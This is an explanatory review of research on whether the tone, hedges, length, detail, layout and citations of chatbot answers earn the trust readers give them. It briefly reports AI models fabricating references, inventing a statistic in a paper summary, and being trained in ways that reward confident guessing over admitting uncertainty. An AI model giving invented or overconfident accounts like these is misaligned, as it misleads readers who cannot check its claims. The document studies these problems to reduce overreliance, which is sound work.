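# Making an AI answer's presentation match how reliable it is

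## What surface cues are and what it means for them to match reliability

An AI chatbot's answer has content, which is right or wrong, and a presentation, which includes its tone, length, detail, layout and references. Readers who cannot check the content judge it largely by the presentation. Matching presentation to reliability means shaping answers so that the features that make people trust an answer are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Work on the problem draws on psychology, because psychologists have long studied how people infer what they cannot see from what they can. It also draws on machine learning, the field that develops the large language models behind chatbots, which are programs that generate text a word or part of a word at a time.

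The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutated form of the protein KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes named the target as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D, a different mutation. Suppose each answer were a paragraph that also explained how the drug binds to the protein, gave the year of its approval and ended with a journal reference, so that the two paragraphs differed by one letter. A reader without training in oncology, who normally sees only one of them, would have to judge it by its assured wording, its detail, the presence of a reference and a general opinion of chatbots, all of which would be the same in both cases. Asking again might reveal the disagreement, but it would not show which answer is right.

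### The terms

A *surface cue* is any feature of an answer's presentation that a reader can see without checking the content. The presence of a reference is a surface cue, but opening the source and reading it is checking. *Reliability* is the chance that an answer, or one claim in it, is correct. This distinction matters because the paragraph on sotorasib could be right about the year and wrong about the mutation.

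*Reader confidence* is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be correct after seeing it. *Model confidence* is an estimate, drawn from the model itself, of how likely its answer is to be correct. One way to get this estimate is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often it gives the same answer. Either kind of confidence can be badly wrong. For example, a model that learned a common misconception in training may repeat it every time.

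*Calibration* is agreement between a stated or perceived probability and how often answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being correct are correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. If a chatbot gets 70 of 100 questions right, a reader who gives every answer a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 30 are wrong. A reader who gives each correct answer 95% and each wrong one 90% discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. Readers need discrimination to decide which answers to look up, and they need both to decide whether an answer is safe to act on.

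Calibration can also have different targets when a chatbot expresses its confidence in words, for instance with a *hedge* such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". *Factual calibration* means that the expressed confidence matches how often the model is correct. *Faithful calibration* means that it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is warranted. A model that is confident in a misconception and states it firmly is faithfully calibrated but factually miscalibrated.

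*Cue weight* is how much a reader's trust changes when a surface cue changes but the content's accuracy does not. *Cue validity* is how well the cue predicts whether the answer is correct. The goal is for each cue's validity to match its weight. If readers trust answers much more when they include references, those answers should be right much more often than answers without them. When a cue's weight exceeds its validity, readers accept wrong answers, which is called *overreliance*. When its weight is lower than its validity, they ignore a warning that would have helped them.

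### The lens model

The pairing of weight and validity goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model grew out of an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster, who has to infer tomorrow's weather from cues such as today's temperature and rainfall. On one side of the lens is each cue's relation to what the judge wants to know (its "ecological validity"), and on the other is its relation to the judgment (its "utilization"). Accuracy is the correlation between judgment and truth. In a 1955 study described by Kaufmann and colleagues, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between the psychologists' estimates and the patients' tested IQ was 0.47.

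When the model is applied to a chatbot's answer, correctness replaces tomorrow's weather and the reader's confidence replaces the forecast. A reader may misjudge an answer because the cues carry little information, because the reader relies on the wrong cues, or because the reader judges inconsistently. The model is useful in practice because it separates these faults. The cues are also correlated with one another. If long answers also tend to be detailed and referenced, an observer cannot tell from readers' trust alone which feature produced that trust.

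Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, observed that a cue's "subjective weight" can be lower or higher than its validity, and suspected that it is higher in many social stereotypes. In his study of 46 photographs, judges' estimates of intelligence correlated with the truth at between zero and 0.1. His standard for a well-adjusted perceiver was that cues should rank in the same order by use as by validity. This is less demanding than requiring the size of each weight to match the size of the cue's validity.

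Brunswik also insisted that a cue's validity depends on the situations in which it occurs. In one study, a researcher stopped a student at sampled moments in her day and measured the true size of whatever she was looking at and the size of its image on her retina. The two sizes had a correlation of 0.70 across 93 situations, but only 0.14 without the objects smaller than 10 centimetres. Likewise, the validity of hedges and references in one model's answers to trivia questions may be a poor guide to their validity in another model's medical advice.

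### Why the cues inform when people use them

Trusting a confident person is often sensible. Thomas and McFadyen proposed in 1995 that people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and that listeners who share their interests are persuaded accordingly. They called this the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both claims in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. Pairs of students tried to identify the same suspect among nine photographs, with money depending on the outcome. One partner had a good likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's. Having the better likeness made partners more confident, and their confidence made them more persuasive. In a later experiment the effect was about as strong over instant messaging as face to face, which suggests that words alone can produce it.

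Pulford and colleagues state two conditions for the heuristic to work. The parties must want the same outcome, so a buyer shouldn't take a used-car dealer's assurance at face value. Most speakers must also match their confidence to their knowledge. Reputation helps encourage this because, according to *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), a false claim damages a confident speaker's reputation more than a hesitant speaker's.

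That penalty applies only if listeners find out that the adviser was wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah and colleagues (2013) found that confident advisers who turned out to be wrong received low credibility ratings. When feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly, however, participants trusted confident advisers and were less likely to check their advice. The reader of a chatbot's answer about sotorasib is in much the same position. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, so an average cue weight can hide readers who respond in opposite directions.

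Ease of reading, which psychologists call fluency, affects trust in a less deliberate way. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. The students judged the statements that were easier to read true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, compared with roughly 0.49 for repeating a statement.

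*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) defends the habit of treating fluency as a sign of truth. Statements become fluent through repetition, so if most of the statements a person meets are true, a fluent statement is more likely true than false. This argument is sound on its assumptions, but one of them is that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. Fluency therefore doesn't help a person identify the false statements among those they have already met. If a chatbot is always fluent and right nine times in ten, the argument justifies about 90% confidence in each answer but doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

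Effort also helps keep human cues honest. Economists since Michael Spence in the 1970s have argued that a signal is credible when it requires a sacrifice from the sender, and *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies the idea to writing, where the sacrifice may be time, effort or reputation. A person who supplies exact figures and a reference has usually had to look them up. A language model uses about as much computation to produce an invented reference as a real one of the same length. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that a human speaker stakes a reputation and has interests that a listener can weigh, while a model trained towards what readers prefer sounds trustworthy without being accountable. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, in which 44.5% of the references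 were fabricated.

The best evidence for what happens when a cue no longer takes effort to produce comes from a labour market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, an application one standard deviation more tailored than another raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it reflected effort and effort predicted finishing the job. Once language models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker finished, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. In Brunswik's terms, the cue lost its validity and employers gave it less weight. But employers see whether the work gets done, while readers of chatbot answers often get no such feedback, so there is less reason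 to expect them to adjust the weight they give to cues.

The argument from effort removes one reason for surface cues to be valid. The cues may still be informative, since a model may write in more detail about well-documented subjects and also be right about them more often. Their validity therefore has to be measured. It could also be raised, because a model's internal activity can carry information about correctness that its answers don't show. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies the lens model to language models as judges, cites evidence that simple classifiers reading this activity can detect whether a model's answers are correct better than is possible from the answers alone.

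### How a chatbot is trained

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, in stages. In pretraining, engineers feed the network a very large amount of text and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. To predict well, the network has to learn both facts and how people state them, such as how a pharmacology review sounds, how a reference is formatted, and where a year goes in a sentence. The style is probably easier to learn, because it recurs across millions of documents while a particular fact may appear in only a few. The finished network outputs a probability for every possible next word. Chatbots usually pick the next word partly at random, according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

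Preference training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically start with example dialogues, then show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a second network, the *reward model*, to give a higher score to the answer people would choose. It stands in for the raters, who could never read everything a chatbot produces during training. The reward model captures whatever predicted the choices, and raters without the time or knowledge to check a claim choose partly on presentation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot on the choices directly.)

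In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score may come from a reward model or, often for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. If a correct answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, the model scores higher on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. A developer who wants confident wording, detail or references to match an answer's reliability can build that into the score if there is some estimate of reliability to use.

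### Three kinds of remedy

Developers can change the answer itself, making its wording more tentative or its claims less specific where it is more likely to be wrong. This raises the validity of cues that readers already use, so they don't have to learn new ones. But it requires retraining the model or rewriting its answers, and it fails if the model ends up hedging everything equally.

They can instead leave the answer alone and put an indicator beside it, such as a percentage or a coloured highlight. This new cue is as valid as the estimate behind it, but the assured prose still on the screen can weaken its effect. The indicator also has to vary with reliability, which a blanket "Made with AI" label does not. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels on news headlines lowered perceived accuracy even when the headlines were true. Ibrahim and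 colleagues divide the field into changes to the model, the surrounding system and the user, and count confidence scores among changes to the model. Here they belong with the indicators, because readers have to notice and interpret a score separately from the answer.

The remaining option is to teach readers to change how much weight they give each cue. Kubsch prefers this because a safe tool in a classroom protects nobody outside it. Readers' weights can change, as in an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe. Participants first saw easy-to-read statements that were always false, and afterwards took ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. But those participants learned from statements whose truth was known, and the pattern was consistent. If a chatbot's tone and detail are the same in right and wrong answers, teaching can at most help readers disregard them. Information about which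 answers are reliable then has to come from changing the answer or adding an indicator.

Researchers first measure which features of an answer people trust and whether citations deserve that trust. They then estimate how reliable each answer is and score how closely its presentation matches that reliability. Next, they look for what in training breaks the match, and train models to restore it in the wording, the detail and the answer as a whole. They test on people last, because a better benchmark score does not guarantee that people will judge the answers more accurately.

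## Measuring how much trust tone, length, detail and layout carry

Tone, length, detail and layout tend to vary together in ordinary answers, so researchers use experiments to measure how much each one affects trust. They write versions of the same answer that differ in one feature and randomly assign each reader to one version. Any systematic difference in trust between the versions is the effect of that feature.

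Researchers usually start with questions that most readers can't answer themselves, collect an AI answer to each and note which answers are right. They then write versions of each answer that differ in presentation, for example one that opens with "I'm not sure, but" and one that doesn't. Each reader sees only one version of any answer. Readers may state the probability that the answer is correct, which measures their confidence directly, or answer the question with the AI's help, which shows their reliance on it. Researchers usually measure reliance by how often the reader's final answer matches the AI's. Some readers would have reached that answer anyway, so a careful study also includes a group that answers without seeing the AI's answer.

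The set of answers has to include both right and wrong ones. A cue that raises trust looks helpful if every answer is right and harmful if every answer is wrong, and neither experiment shows whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Because hedges are assigned at random, hedged answers in the experiment are right about as often as unhedged ones, so a hedge may affect readers' trust but doesn't predict whether an answer is right. Readers who sense this may start to ignore the hedges, and the experiment would then underestimate how much the same words affect trust in a system that hedges its less reliable answers.

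Colombatto and colleagues found that identical text seems more confident when readers think an AI wrote it. Measurements of how much each cue affects trust in human advisers may therefore not apply to chatbots.

### Tone and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the models' confidence and readers' confidence in the same answers. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each judged 40 answers from one of three models, which newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not its numerical confidence.

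For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave each of the four letters. For the trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of "true". They scored discrimination with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. They scored calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted answers into bands of similar confidence, took the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

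When the models explained their answers in their ordinary way, model confidence, measured by the models' probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers' confidence in the same answers had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing, so very little of the information in the probabilities reached readers through the text. Readers who thought they knew a subject judged the answers about as well as those who didn't.

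Readers of the exam answers were also overconfident, but the choice of questions may partly explain that. The researchers chose questions spread evenly over the range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o, for example, got 85% of an initial 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 that readers saw. A reader who had learned from everyday use to expect 85% would look overconfident on such a set however the explanations were written. The choice of questions is less able to explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because a high general opinion of chatbots raises confidence in both.

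For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied tone and length. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and it gave a full explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement of about nine words. Each step up in stated certainty raised reader confidence. The evidence was very strong, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models. (A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Above 10 is strong evidence of an effect and below a third is moderate evidence that there is none. It does not give the size of the effect.)

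Each increase in length also raised readers' confidence. The Bayes factor was 25 for long over short explanations and above 100 for short explanations over bare statements. The extra text did not help readers judge which answers were correct. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Both figures are below the 0.59 to 0.60 for ordinary explanations, probably because the randomly assigned tones shifted readers' confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct.

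Both manipulations also changed the content of the explanations. Longer explanations offer more reasons, so the length result is better read as the effect of extra explanation than of word count alone, and padding might have less effect. The tones differed in content because the prompt for the least certain version asked the model to explain why it wasn't sure. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together, and therefore have the same velocity afterwards. The long hedged version argued that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, and one short hedged version ended by naming a different option as the correct one. Readers who trusted these versions less may have been responding to bad arguments as well as to tentative wording.

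A follow-up experiment with 81 other participants largely deals with this problem for tone. The models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure while keeping most of the reasoning the same, and matching tone to confidence had similar benefits.

### Matching tone to model confidence

Steyvers and colleagues estimated those benefits by simulation. Under their rule, the reader should see the "not sure" version if model confidence is at or below a lower threshold, the "sure" version if it is above an upper threshold, and the "somewhat sure" version otherwise. For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. Participants had already seen all three tones, assigned at random, so the researchers kept only the ratings in which the tone fit the rule.

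| Model | AUC, model confidence | AUC, readers, ordinary text | AUC, readers, matched tone | ECE, model confidence | ECE, readers, ordinary text | ECE, readers, matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

The rule closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap between readers and model for GPT-3.5, half of it for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. That is a large improvement for a rule that uses three phrases and no training. But these figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to score the rule. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which closes a little over a third of the gap. Also,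 nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose tone consistently followed its confidence. People who did might learn to take the phrases more seriously, or might stop noticing them.

In the exam experiments, applying the rule helped participants judge the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. A reader who learns that option A is doubtful still has to choose between B, C and D, and these participants lacked the knowledge to do so. Matched tone is therefore likely to be most useful when readers can look something up, ask someone or decide not to act.

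### Hedges when readers can check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave readers that opportunity. Their 404 participants in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked, including the web. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant, with text taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight answers were wrong. In one of these three groups, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The last group saw no hedges. The hedged answers were chosen at random and the rest of the text stayed the same, so this is a much cleaner test of wording.

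When the AI's answers had no hedges, participants agreed with them on 80.9% of questions, and 63.9% of participants' final answers were correct. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised the share of correct answers to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, the figures were 77.6% and 67.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. People who never saw the AI's answers happened to agree with them on 58.4% of questions. This group had the most correct final answers, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

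These figures compare whole groups, including the answers that had no hedge. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group gives a different result. An impersonal hedge cut agreement by about 14 points, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge cut it by about 6 points, which was not significant. The first-person hedges probably lowered trust in the assistant as a whole. Participants who saw them more often blamed the AI's own limitations for the uncertainty (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges) and were less keen to use the system. The impersonal hedges seem to have acted more on trust in the particular answers that contained them, which is closer to what a developer wants. Participants' stated confidence in the AI's answers fits this explanation less well, because the first-person hedge made the larger difference within its group (0.44 points on a five-point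 scale, compared with 0.30 for the impersonal hedge).

Randomly placed hedges improved accuracy even though they could not show people which answers were wrong, because they could prompt people to check. Participants reported doing their own web search on 34.1% of the answers with a first-person hedge and on 23.0% of those without one. Checking fixed more errors than it introduced. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0%, and when the AI was right, it lowered the share from 92.2% to 89.2%. Impersonal hedges produced a larger gain (32.8% to 48.0%) but also a larger loss (94.8% to 83.1%). The yes-or-no format also helped, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" has the right answer.

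That net benefit depends heavily on the AI being wrong half the time. If the same effects held for an assistant that is right nine times in ten, random first-person hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged questions by about two points, and impersonal ones by about nine. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, and people might react differently to a better assistant. Still, the experiment is not a reason to simply add more hedges, because with an accurate model, hedges help only if they fall mainly on the wrong answers.

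### Detail and assertive wording

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 participants each judged 24 claims, half of them factual and half matters of opinion. They recorded their belief about each claim on a slider from 0 to 100, excluding 50, before and after reading an AI response. The researchers measured how many points each belief moved towards the AI's side (a "belief shift") and whether it crossed the midpoint (a "belief switch").

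The responses had two levels of detail and three levels of confidence. A response with little detail had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a detailed one had at least two of each. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, high-confidence ones contained assertive words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither.

Beliefs moved towards the AI by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after assertive ones. In the statistical model, extra detail added about 3.7 points and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4. Plain wording roughly doubled those odds compared with hedged wording, but assertive wording had no significant effect on them. Detailed responses in plain wording were the most persuasive. The differences were much larger among people who began unsure, as people who ask a chatbot a question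 often are.

The AI was always right on the factual claims, so a more persuasive response was also more helpful, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment therefore measures how much detail helps persuade people of true claims, but not how much it leads them to accept false ones, which is the greater worry with a chatbot. "Detail" here also combines facts, figures and citations, any one of which might account for most of the effect.

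Some of the apparent distrust in such data comes from people misreading the response. Beliefs moved away from the AI's side in 19.3% of trials, more often after hedged responses (22.7%) than after plain ones (17.6%). In about one trial in ten, participants misidentified which side the AI had taken, and these participants were far more likely to move away from the side it had actually taken. Tone made no clear difference to how often people misread the response.

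### Do the tone experiments agree?

Kim and colleagues' unhedged answers correspond to Wu and colleagues' medium-confidence responses, since neither contained markers of doubt or certainty. In both experiments, adding hedges to this plain text made people follow the AI less.

Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am sure" earned more trust than "I am somewhat sure", whereas Wu and colleagues found that the middle level of confidence earned the most. These results seem to conflict, but "somewhat sure" is a mild hedge, while the middle level in Wu and colleagues' experiment was plain assertion. Both results fit a pattern in which trust rises as hedges disappear, then levels off or falls slightly once the wording becomes insistent. The fall is less certain, because Wu and colleagues compared the plain and assertive tones only with the hedged one, not with each other.

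Some independent evidence supports it. In an experiment at Aalborg University with 24 participants, confident answers raised trust on the whole, but some people became sceptical when the chatbot sounded too confident, particularly if it couldn't back up what it wrote. This resembles Palmeira and Heath's finding that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert. A difference between the tasks could also matter, because Wu and colleagues' participants had committed to a view before the AI contradicted or supported it. People may resist a forceful contradiction more than a forceful answer to a question on which they have no opinion.

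Tentative wording lowers readers' trust more dependably than emphatic wording raises it. Since readers already trust plain text nearly as much as tone can make them, a developer whose model writes plainly by default can use tentative wording to mark doubtful answers but can do little with emphatic wording to mark especially reliable ones.

### Fluency and conversational style

In these experiments, tone meant explicit statements of certainty. Chatbots also differ in how well they write and how conversational they sound. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that people rate an eloquent system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers.

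This result alone doesn't show how much fluency affects ratings, because the systems differ in both style and accuracy. If readers noticed some of the errors and lowered their ratings for them, eloquence must have raised the ratings by the same amount. If they noticed none, equal ratings would mean that eloquence had no effect. In either case, the ratings would not help anyone decide which system to believe. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would also need to test an eloquent system that is right and a curt one that is wrong.

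*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar kept accuracy constant by making every answer false. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one prompt from a list and received misinformation in a more or a less conversational style. Some could also check the answer. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even though some of the claims were absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers attribute this to conversation weakening people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition.

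The experiment included no true answers, so it shows that conversational style can increase overreliance, but not that it makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. It might raise trust in good health advice by the same amount. Not every friendly manner increases overreliance. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and report that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. Politeness and conversational style overlap in ordinary speech, but they are separate cues, so a developer who wants to use either should test it separately.

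### Specificity and layout

There is much less evidence on exact figures and names. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was a qualitative analysis of poems about environmental change written in community workshops and did not look at memory. Illingworth caught the error only through knowing the paper, and remarks that a figure like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". The anecdote illustrates how specific details might increase trust, but one author's reaction cannot show by how much.

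The experiments above didn't test specific figures separately from other details. Wu and colleagues' detailed responses had more statistics than the others, but also more facts and citations. A figure's effect is hard to isolate because adding one also changes the claim. "Poetry boosts memory by 27%" claims more than "poetry boosts memory" and can be false when the vaguer sentence is true. A fair test would compare vague and exact versions that are both true, and others that are both false, so that readers' reaction to the figure isn't confused with its effect on accuracy.

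Layout should be the easiest cue to isolate, since a researcher can turn a paragraph into a bulleted list without changing a word. Yet very few experiments change only the lists, bold type or headings and then measure how likely readers think the answer is to be correct. We have more evidence on which layouts people prefer when they vote between answers, but someone can like a tidy list without thinking it more accurate.

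The closest results concern appearance more broadly. Researchers who presented the same text in different interfaces, one of them styled like Wikipedia, found similar credibility ratings in each. Reber and Schwarz did find a small effect of readability, with statements in easier-to-read colours judged true slightly more often. If headings and bullets have an effect of that size, an experiment that showed each person one layout would need around 930 people per layout for an 80% chance of detecting it, though fewer would be needed if each person rated many answers in both layouts. Kim and colleagues had about 100 people in each group. A small experiment that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that layout doesn't matter, and developers don't yet have a good estimate of how much trust a heading or a bulleted list adds to a wrong answer.

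The table sets out the estimates. The effect sizes use different scales, so their order of magnitude can't be compared from row to row.

| Cue | Design | Effect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | Steyvers and colleagues: "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"; 179 readers | Each step raised reader confidence (Bayes factors above 100) | Hedged versions also gave weaker reasons; older models |
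| Length of explanation | Steyvers and colleagues: same readers, three lengths | Longer text raised confidence (Bayes factors of 25 and above 100); discrimination no better | Longer text also gave more reasons |
| First-person hedge | Kim and colleagues: hedges placed at random; 404 participants in four groups | Agreement down 6.1 points, accuracy up 8.9, compared with no hedges | Eight questions; AI wrong on half |
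| Impersonal hedge | Kim and colleagues: same experiment | Agreement down 3.3 points between groups (not significant), and 13.8 between hedged and unhedged answers | As above |
| Hedged, plain or assertive wording | Wu and colleagues: beliefs before and after; 304 participants | Shifts of 10.6, 15.6 and 13.2 points out of 100 | AI always right on factual claims; plain and assertive not compared directly |
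| Detail | Wu and colleagues: same experiment | About 3.7 points more shift; odds of a switch multiplied by about 2.4 | Combines facts, statistics and citations |
| Eloquence | Radboud University: eloquent and wrong against curt and right | Equal ratings | Style and accuracy change together |
| Conversational style | Liao and Sundar, as McVerry reports: false health advice; 477 participants | Higher credibility; size not given | No true answers for comparison |
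| Specificity | No experiment that isolates it | Unknown | Changing it also changes the claim |
| Layout | Nearest is Reber and Schwarz's test of text colour | About 0.13 of a standard deviation | Short statements, with no lists, bold type or headings |

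## Checking whether citations earn the trust they attract

A citation is a surface cue like tone or length, but readers can also use it to check the claim. Most readers don't open the source, but those who do may find that it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Whether citations deserve the trust they attract therefore depends on how much they increase people's trust in an answer and how often the cited sources support its claims. Researchers measure these separately.

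### How much trust citations add

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some people got citations that were the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others got unrelated links from earlier participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

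Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Their only direct comparison of random citations with no citations covered just the answers whose citations people had checked, and it found no difference.

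A much larger experiment gives better evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine public issues, such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The text of the answers was the same with and without links, so the extra trust came from the links alone. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. When Li and Aral analysed each issue separately, the effect of links was significant for only three of the nine, so its size may depend on the topic.

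Votes between competing answers show a similar pattern. Search Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots that can search the web, and vote for the answer they prefer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether cited pages supported, contradicted or were irrelevant to the claims in about 800 of these conversations. They estimated how each kind of citation predicted the votes, on a scale where zero means no association. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant association. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked. Votes also measure preference, not trust.

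Specialists may be harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question. For each standard deviation of difference, an answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its citations were spread over more sources, but 3.5 points less likely if it had more citations in total. In a set of 169 comparisons, annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points.

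Search Arena's users, by contrast, favoured answers with more citations. The two results may be compatible. Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant, so an extra citation in their analysis often repeats a source already cited. Scientists may also find a sentence with five references tiresome.

Developers often use language models in place of human judges, and Hou and colleagues tested four of them on the same comparisons. The models saw only the answers and could not open the sources. They favoured varied citations more strongly than the human researchers did. The same difference in variety made an answer 1.8 points more likely to win with the researchers and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the models. In a further test on the smaller set, Hou and colleagues damaged one answer's reference list. Scrambling the titles or changing the years made the models 5.9 to 20.1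 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the links, so that each title led to another reference's page, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it.

### When citations help readers catch errors

Few readers check citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over a citation to see its web address in 9.8% of the answers that had citations. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because doubtful people are more likely to check. Finding a random link didn't lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

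Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether real, relevant sources help people who can consult them. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some of its responses gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, three clickable sources or both. The table shows how often participants gave the chatbot's answer as their own.

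| Chatbot's answer | Answer only | With sources | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a developer would want. (In the first column, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.) Even with sources, participants accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and they were more confident in their final answers than when the chatbot gave none.

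Part of the benefit probably came from reading the sources. Participants clicked at least one source in about a quarter of the responses that had them, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any. When the chatbot was wrong, participants gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time even when they clicked, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when they had none. Since participants chose whether to click, some of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

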